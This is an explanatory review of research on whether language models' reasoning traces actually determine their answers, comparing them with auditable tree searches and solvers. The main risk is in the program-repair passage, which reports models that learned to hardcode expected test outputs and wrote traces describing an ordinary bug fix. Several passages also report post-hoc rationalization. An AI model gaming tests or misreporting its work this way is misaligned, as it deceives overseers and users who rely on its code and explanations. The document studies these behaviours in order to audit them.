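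In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied the full R1 model and GPT-OSS-120B on general exam questions and on much harder graduate-level science questions. They used a probe to predict each model's final answer and, as a comparison, made the models answer early. They also had another language model read the text so far and report whether that text had settled on an answer.

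On an exam question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave R1's eventual answer more than 90% confidence before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The researchers call such reasoning performative. On a question about Python, the probe also reached about 90% confidence, but in the wrong option. R1 then identified a difference between two Python versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

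To measure this across many questions, the researchers compared how fast the probe and the text reader improved as the trace went on. A score near zero means they improved at about the same rate. A high score means the reader improved faster, because the probe could already predict the answer. R1 scored 0.417 on the exam questions and 0.012 on the harder science questions. GPT-OSS-120B's score fell less, from 0.435 to 0.227. In smaller versions of R1, the probe predicted the answer less well at the start, as expected if a weaker model has to work out more of its answers in writing.

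Scalena and colleagues found that where the boundary fell depended more on the model family than on the problems. The two studies may differ because Scalena's team excluded questions the model could answer correctly without a trace, which removed many of the easy cases behind Boppana's result.

R1 changed course or reconsidered about 45 times per 1,000 steps in ordinary traces, but only 20 times in traces where the probe was highly confident throughout. In some tests, these expressions of doubt tended to follow a change in the probe's output, while in others they came before one or showed no clear relation to it. An auditor can therefore treat frequent reconsideration as weak evidence that the model was uncertain, but can't assume that the word "wait" marks where its answer changed.

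#### Checks that find nothing

When a model checks its answer and doesn't change it, the check may have found no mistake, or the model may have ignored the check. The studies of commitment points can't always distinguish these cases. Boppana and colleagues found that stopping R1 once the probe was 95% confident kept 97% of its accuracy on the exam questions and saved 68% of the tokens. The checking was therefore rarely needed, but the lost 3% may include questions where it would have corrected the answer.

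Tree searches also have commitment points. In the ten-simulation example, B took the lead on the fifth simulation, and the last five did not change the move, though they could have. If the sixth simulation had returned −1, a certain loss, the search would have gone back to A and ended with six visits to A and four to B. The selection formula guarantees that such a result would affect the search. There is no such guarantee for a language model, so researchers have to plant a mistake after the commitment point and check whether the answer changes.

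### How difficulty changes the role of the trace

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether models follow errors more often on harder tasks. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They recorded how often the model ended with a wrong answer. The questions came from school mathematics, exams in many subjects, and a collection of hard reasoning problems.

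| Model | School mathematics | Exam questions | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma followed errors more often on the kinds of question it was less able to answer. It answered 86.5% of the original mathematics questions correctly, 74.8% of the exam questions and 57.9% of the reasoning problems. The model with R1's reasoning training generally followed fewer errors, and the rate at which it followed them did not rise steadily with difficulty. Jia and Mu suggest that the training made it more likely to check its work.

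The kind of edit could explain some of Gemma's results, because the researchers changed numbers in the mathematics traces and inserted false statements in the others. They therefore tried both kinds of edit on easy and hard arithmetic. False statements in the school mathematics traces still led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time. On hard multi-step arithmetic, altered numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time and false statements 18.6%. Difficulty clearly mattered, but on hard arithmetic it also mattered whether the edit changed a number the model was about to use.

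Automatic scoring also overstated the rate for the hard reasoning problems. It gave 44%, while human annotators found 24% on a random sample. That is still higher than the rates for the exam questions (15%) and the school mathematics (zero), but by a smaller margin.

Among the exam subjects, Gemma's rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for general facts about the world. Recalling a fact doesn't require a long calculation, so the necessity argument can't explain why the model followed so many errors on general facts. More likely, it was uncertain of the fact and accepted what was written in the trace. A model can therefore depend on the text either because it is uncertain of the answer or because it needs somewhere to store intermediate results, and only the second case resembles a search that uses its own findings.

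Jia and Mu tested only models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, far smaller than current leading systems. Their edits were also off-policy, meaning the models hadn't generated the edited steps themselves. Gemma's 3.9% on school mathematics shows it could recover from a planted error, but it may have relied more on the original step than this figure suggests.

### A tree built around the trace

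To avoid planting text, researchers can leave the trace as it is and measure how the chance of reaching its answer changes with each step. Du and colleagues did this by having a model continue from every point in a trace 50 times. They define the advantage of a step a, after the text s, as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the chance of reaching the trace's final answer from the text before a step, and Q(s, a) is the chance once the step has been added. In one geometry problem, two steps with almost the same wording affected this chance differently. Adding the question of whether there was an error in the problem setup left the chance unchanged. Later, adding the question of whether the error was in the coordinates of point A, which it was, raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

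This procedure grows a tree with the original trace as its trunk. Each branching point has a number of continuations and an average result, much like N and Q in AlphaZero's tree. Each continuation runs to an answer, like a rollout in the first AlphaGo. The estimates are noisy. If the true chance is near 50% both before and after a step, 50 continuations at each point give the difference a standard error of 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues therefore looked for lasting shifts across the series of estimates, and counted a step as consequential if it very probably changed the chance by more than 10 points.

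Only 1.8% of the steps met this standard in the main test set, which was generated by the small Qwen3-1.7B model with its reasoning mode off. The share was even lower with that mode on. Hard problems were more likely than easy ones to have at least one consequential step. Adding an expert's opinion to questions about moral disputes reduced the share of traces with such a step from 58% to 15%, because the opinion usually settled the answer before the reasoning began.

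A step with no advantage may still be necessary. Suppose a model evaluates a long logical expression and always gets each part right. Its chance of success is close to 100% from the start, so no step can raise it much, even though the model may need every intermediate result. The 1.8% therefore measures something different from the share of working steps that Zhao and colleagues found by altering numbers.

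#### What readers of the text can find

Du and colleagues then tested whether language models could identify a trace's consequential steps from its wording. Without special training, even the best model did far worse than the limit set by noise in the sampled estimates. The researchers also trained models on measured traces and looked at the 0.5% of steps that each model ranked as most important.

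In traces that ended in a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of the top-ranked steps were consequential, close to the limit of about 61% set by noise. One likely reason is that wrong answers often came from a sudden final statement, which is easy to spot. In traces that ended in the right answer, only 8% to 16% of the top-ranked steps were consequential, against a limit of about 72%. People might do better, but these results give auditors reason to doubt that they can recognise the decisive step by reading.

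#### Statistics that the model never used

Researchers gather their statistics after the model has answered, whereas AlphaZero gathers its statistics before it moves. At each point in the original run, the model wrote one continuation and had no record of how others would have ended, so the researchers' tree played no part in producing the answer.

Building such a tree also takes a lot of computation. A trace of 300 steps requires about 15,000 continuations, and the auditor needs access to the same model with the same settings. If the developer has withdrawn or retrained the model, the auditor can't estimate what each step contributed from the stored text alone.

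### From an average to one decision

Answers depend most on the trace when a model works near the limit of its ability, especially on arithmetic with many steps, and least when it does simple sums or recalls familiar facts. A routine loan decision may be closer to the easy cases. Within a trace, the text written before the model commits to an answer affects that answer most.

Even a strong average effect doesn't show what happened in a particular case. Suppose researchers test 1,000 loan decisions and find that replacing the paragraph about debts in the chain of thought reverses 700 of them. A rejected applicant's case could be among the 700 or the other 300. AlphaZero's rule of playing the most-visited move has no such exceptions in match play.

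The auditor could instead resample the applicant's own trace, generating 100 continuations from just before the paragraph about debts and 100 from just after it. If 55 of the first set and 90 of the second end in rejection, the paragraph made rejection more likely. But more than half of the first set also end in rejection, so the auditor couldn't tell the applicant whether they would have got the loan without that paragraph.

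## Whether the tree's guarantee can be built into language models

The auditor couldn't give the loan applicant a definite answer because no stated rule turned the model's paragraphs into a decision. Developers can add such a rule by running the model inside a search program that chooses among pieces of its text, or by having the model write a formal program that a solver executes. Training the model to depend more on its trace or attaching an explanation to the decision wouldn't add a rule, but either could make the decision easier to audit.

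### Searching over pieces of text

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, had an outside program search through text written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. One of their tasks was the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. With the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the search goes as follows:

1. The program asks the model for possible first steps. The model might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
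2. The program asks the model three times whether the remaining numbers can still reach 24. Each time, the model answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible".
3. The program turns these verdicts into scores, keeps the five best steps and drops the others.
4. It does the same for the second and third steps, picks the branch with the highest score, and asks the model to write out the answer.

Suppose "sure" counts as 2, "maybe" as 1 and "impossible" as 0, and the program keeps only the highest-scoring step. If 13 − 9 = 4 gets two verdicts of "sure" and one of "maybe", it scores 5. If 10 − 4 = 6 gets one "sure" and two of "maybe", it scores 4. The program drops this second step, although it also leads to a solution, 6 × (13 − 9) = 24. An auditor with the stored verdicts can confirm the choice and work out that changing one of the first step's "sure" verdicts to "impossible" would have reversed it.

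GPT-4 solved 4% of a set of hard puzzles with an ordinary chain of thought and 74% with the search. Even with 100 separate chains per puzzle, only 49% of the puzzles had a correct solution in at least one chain. About 60% of the chains failed at the first step.

The stored scores don't show why the model gave its verdicts. Yao and colleagues also tried small crosswords, where the program abandons a branch if the model rates any remaining clue as impossible to fill. It sometimes abandoned puzzles that it had already solved. The researchers suspect this happened because GPT-4 didn't recognize rare words. For example, it treated "agend", an old form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda". A stored tree would show which verdict ended the branch, but the researchers had to work out the likely reason themselves.

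Yao and colleagues argue that their method makes decisions more interpretable because the tree consists of readable language. That language is easier to read than MuZero's vectors, but any reasoning the model writes before a verdict is a small chain of thought, and an auditor has the same reasons to doubt it as any other chain of thought.

#### A current system

*Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) presents ReSCALE, which adapts a Gumbel variant of AlphaZero to text. Each move in the tree is a sentence. The language model samples several next sentences, and a value network estimates how likely each one is to lead to a correct answer. The researchers trained the value network on solutions the model had written for problems with known answers.

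To choose the next sentence, the program first ranks the candidates by the probability the model gives each one, plus random noise. It might keep eight of them and run 24 simulations in three rounds. In the first round, each candidate gets one simulation and the program eliminates the worse half. The remaining four get two simulations each, and the last two get four each. The program adds the winner to the answer and starts a new search for the sentence after it.

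After each round, the program ranks the candidates by

score = noise + log(probability) + (50 + highest visit count) × value

The value has much more weight than the probability. After the first round, a value 0.1 higher adds 5.1 to a sentence's score, while being six times as probable adds only 1.8. The choice among the surviving sentences therefore depends mostly on the value network, which outputs a number without giving reasons. The noise matters most at the start, when an unlucky draw can eliminate a sentence before the program has evaluated it.

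The researchers compared ReSCALE with a search that used AlphaZero's usual selection formula. Both used Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023. The table gives the share of school mathematics problems and Game of 24 puzzles that each search solved as it got larger.

| Size of search | School mathematics, usual formula | School mathematics, ReSCALE | Game of 24, usual formula | Game of 24, ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
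| Small | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

With the usual formula, the largest searches did worse than the medium ones. Ugadiarov and colleagues found out why by examining the stored trees behind wrong answers. The search had mostly visited a few sentences, and the program then chose the most visited one even when a rarely visited alternative might have been better. They fixed this by changing the search rule, without retraining the model. An ordinary chain of thought can't be repaired this way because it has no separate rule to change.

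#### What the stored tree leaves open

In AlphaZero's tree, the rules of chess determine the position after each move, but in a tree of text the model writes whatever comes next, and a false sentence can get a high score. The tree also doesn't show whether a sentence depends on the ones before it. The last sentence of a ReSCALE answer has the form "The answer is 24", and the model might have got that number directly from the question. The search determines which sentences make up the answer, but it doesn't prevent the model from taking this shortcut within a branch.

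The scoring method can also reward the wrong things. *MCTS-Reasoning* (2026), a self-published specification for this kind of search, saves each tree to a file with its text, visit counts and values, so anyone can recompute the answer by following the most visited branch. One of its several methods for scoring a finished solution gives credit for step-by-step structure, mathematical notation and statements of verification, so a solution could win partly because it looked careful, and the visit counts would not show this.

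### The same search outside and inside the model

A model can also write out the whole search itself. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tried both approaches with one model in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024). They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer on text records of board games. Given a chess position, it lists legal moves with a predicted chance of winning for each. It can also write out the position a move leads to.

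In the external version, a separate program runs an MCTS with the model's predictions and applies a final rule to choose the move. The model reached an estimated chess rating of 2923 without search, 2988 with 100 simulations and 3209 with 2,000. The model also replaced the game engine, so the positions in the tree were its own predictions. These were correct for all the puzzle positions the researchers tested and for 99.6% of a set of randomly generated boards. If the model's output doesn't follow the required format, the program steers the search away from that branch. This check wouldn't catch a wrong position in the right format, but an auditor could find it with any chess program.

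To build the internal version, the researchers converted search trees into text and trained the model to write similar ones. In a single response, the model writes its candidate moves, the opponent's replies and their values, and then its choice. It played better when the prompt asked for a larger search. In one position, it first rated a move to d6 highest, then looked one step further along three lines and switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

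For an auditor, the difference lies in how the final move is chosen from the tree. Suppose move A's estimated chance of winning falls from 60% to 35% after the opponent's best reply, while move B's falls from 50% to 45%. An outside program that picks the move with the best chance after the reply has to play B. A language model that wrote the same tree could still play A, because it generates its final move like any other token.

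In a sample of 5,980 positions, 99.6% of the written trees had the requested number of branches and levels, but this figure covers only the trees' shape. An auditor can recompute the best move from the written values and check whether the model played it. If the model played a different move, the tree can't be a full account of the decision. Even when the moves match, the auditor would still have to alter a value to test whether the move depended on the tree.

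### Letting a solver compute the answer

*Logic-LM* (2023) instead has the language model translate a problem into a formal language. A solver, a conventional program that applies the rules of logic, then works out the answer, and a language model or a fixed set of rules puts it back into words.

*Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) gives an example with invented words, so that a model can't answer from general knowledge. The question is whether Stella is not red.

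| Sentence in the problem | Formal version |
|---|---|
| Stella is a dumpus. | dumpus(Stella, True) |
| Every dumpus is not red. | dumpus(x, True) >> red(x, False) |
| Tumpuses are red. | tumpus(x, True) >> red(x, True) |

The solver combines the first two lines and derives red(Stella, False), which means Stella is not red. Anyone can rerun the solver and get the same result. If the model had mistakenly written that Stella was a tumpus, the solver would have derived that she was red.

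*Logic-LM* guarantees faithful reasoning as long as the translation into a formal program is correct. Even when the translation is wrong, the solver's answer still follows from the program. The auditor therefore knows to look for the error in the translation, and can compare the short program with the original sentences line by line.

*SymbolLKG* (2026) claims that this approach offers interpretability and trust that a chain of thought alone cannot provide. In that system, the model translates a problem into code for a solver called Z3. If the code produces an error, the model sees the message and tries again until the code runs or time is up. The claim is fair for the solver's calculation but too strong for the model's translation, because code can run without errors and still misstate the problem.

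The solver also doesn't show why the model wrote that program. A model that already favoured an answer could write a program that produced it, and the solver would confirm the result. The program would then be a post-hoc rationalization in formal language. This would be hard to do in the Stella problem, because every line of the program has to match a sentence.

A loan application leaves the model much more room for choice. Suppose the model writes a rule that rejects anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income, and the solver rejects an applicant at 43%. The applicant can learn exactly what determined the result and how much less debt would have changed it. But if the model writes a new program for every application, the applicant's postcode could have led it to choose 40% instead of 45%. The bank could prevent this by using the same program for everyone and letting the model fill in only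 the incomes and debts, which an auditor can check against the documents.

Some systems do not rely on the solver alone. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) starts with strict logic, then adds a looser stage that uses the model and the solver together, since translations can contain errors and some questions have no unique answer. An auditor would need to know which stage produced a given answer, because only the strict one leaves the inference entirely to the solver.

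### Training the answer to depend on the trace

Many decisions don't fit into a formal language, so some researchers try to strengthen the link between an ordinary trace and its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* sets three requirements for a faithful trace:

- Sufficiency: someone who read only the trace could predict the answer with little uncertainty.
- Completeness: once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing to the prediction.
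- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

A trace can meet one requirement and fail another. For example, a post-hoc rationalization can be sufficient without being necessary, because it clearly indicates the answer but didn't cause it.

A trace can also be complete in this sense without mentioning every input that affected the decision. If a postcode affects a loan decision only by leading the model to write about debts, the trace counts as complete even though it never mentions the postcode.

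The researchers estimate how much an answer depends on each part of the text by calculating how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in the model's representation of each token. They then compare the prompt's share of the total sensitivity with the trace's. They tested these measures on two open models, using questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its traces, and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 did so in 54.3%. The sensitivity measures correctly ranked Qwen as more faithful. Another measure of necessity, based on how much the predicted answers changed when the model couldn't see the trace, incorrectly ranked the distilled model as more faithful.

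#### Changing what the model learns from

The researchers kept the usual reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and changed only the step that adjusts the model's parameters. Their most consistent method, CoT Gradient, lets only the positions in the trace contribute directly to the adjustment. Another method stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt while the adjustment is calculated.

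The researchers tested the methods on three kinds of task. In the first, a small Gemma model did arithmetic with a hint that was right 75% of the time. During ordinary training, it followed wrong hints more and more often, but its traces seldom mentioned them. With all four methods, the traces mentioned hints much more often, and CoT Gradient also clearly improved accuracy when the hint was wrong. The researchers then changed the hint in either the prompt or the trace. After ordinary training, changing it in the prompt had the larger effect on the answer. With three of the four methods, changing it in the trace had an effect about as large or larger.

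The second task was to repair faulty programs. The models could see some of the tests their code had to pass, and they learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. They passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. With ordinary training, the traces almost never revealed the table. CoT Gradient and two of the other methods made it appear in the traces far more often, but the models still cheated.

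In a published example, the trace contains the table but no admission of cheating. The model describes an ordinary bug, says it will give a corrected version, and then writes out the table. An auditor would catch the trick by reading the code but could miss it by reading only the sentences around it.

The third task tested whether the effect carried over to hints the model had not seen in training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics without hints, then gave it wrong hints. CoT Gradient didn't make the model less likely to follow them, but when the model followed a wrong hint, its trace contained the hint's value about 90% of the time. Such mentions became rarer after ordinary training. Accuracy without hints was about the same for both methods.

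These gains are useful, but they are averages from fairly small models. The researchers describe their measures as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests. More importantly, the restrictions apply only during training. The finished model can still draw on the prompt directly when it answers a question, so the training makes this shortcut less likely but doesn't prevent it.

### Explaining a stored tree in words

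When a search has already made the decision, a language model can help people read the record. Lu and colleagues' system answers questions about a saved MCTS tree. Llama 3.3 works out which position and action the user is asking about, and a separate check tests whether the tree contains enough evidence. If it doesn't, the program runs more simulations from the relevant position. Llama then writes an answer from the statistics.

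The researchers tried 21 questions about a simple game in which an agent tries to cross slippery ice without falling into holes. Fifteen of the answers passed every check for whether they mentioned the main evidence. The checks looked for keywords, so an answer could pass with a wrong explanation.

In one published answer, a language model explains why the agent went left. It gives the average value of that move as −0.733, which matches the recorded total of −265.91 over 363 visits. But it puts the risk of going down at 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another. The search used definite numbers, and the language model introduced the mistake when it put them into words. Kowalski and colleagues' text templates avoid this problem because they copy each figure directly from the search data.

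The same answer attributes the choice to the highest average value. If the program chose by visit count, as AlphaZero does in match play, that reason would be wrong even though the figure is right. The extra simulations can show what would probably have happened if the agent had gone another way, but they ran after the decision and can't have influenced it. Mixing them with the original statistics would make the record less reliable, so the system should store them separately.

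### Chess models that write a principal variation

Other models give a move and an explanation together. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) combined a network from Leela Chess Zero with a small language model. The resulting model, QUEEN, writes a paragraph about the position, then gives its best move and a principal variation. Its estimated Lichess rating is 2697, compared with 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2730 for the typical grandmaster on the site.

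The researchers improved QUEEN over seven rounds of training. In each round, QUEEN explained the positions after its three most promising moves, and another language model combined these into an explanation of the original position. The researchers used Stockfish to filter out the worse explanations and trained QUEEN on the rest. The explanations it learned from drew on a small search, but when QUEEN plays, it writes its line in a single response without such a search.

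An AlphaZero principal variation comes from the same tree that determined the move, whereas QUEEN's line is a prediction about how the game should go. If Stockfish finds no mistakes in the line, it is good support for the move, but that doesn't show that QUEEN chose the move because of the line. In the published example, the explanation names the best move before it gives any of the replies, so the written replies can't have led the model to name that move, although the network may have looked ahead internally.

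A mistake here is a move that lowers the expected win rate by at least 10%. On 1,000 positions from human games, 97.1% of QUEEN's first moves were free of mistakes, but only 66.6% of its complete lines were. So nearly a third of its sound first moves were followed by a mistake later in the line. QUEEN evidently doesn't need a sound line to find a sound move. This is only weak evidence that the line played no part, because a mistake several moves later may not affect which first move is best.

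Bhaskar and colleagues tested for one kind of post-hoc explanation, in which QUEEN copies the move that Leela's network prefers and then justifies it. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN disagreed with Leela 53.8% of the time, so it does more than copy Leela's first choice. But the test can't detect whether QUEEN chooses its own move within its layers and justifies it afterwards.

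A chess student may not mind, because a sound line helps them understand why a move is good however the model found it. An auditor who wants to know why QUEEN played the move would need a different experiment, such as having the model write its line before naming a move, changing a reply in that line, and checking whether the model still recommends the same move.
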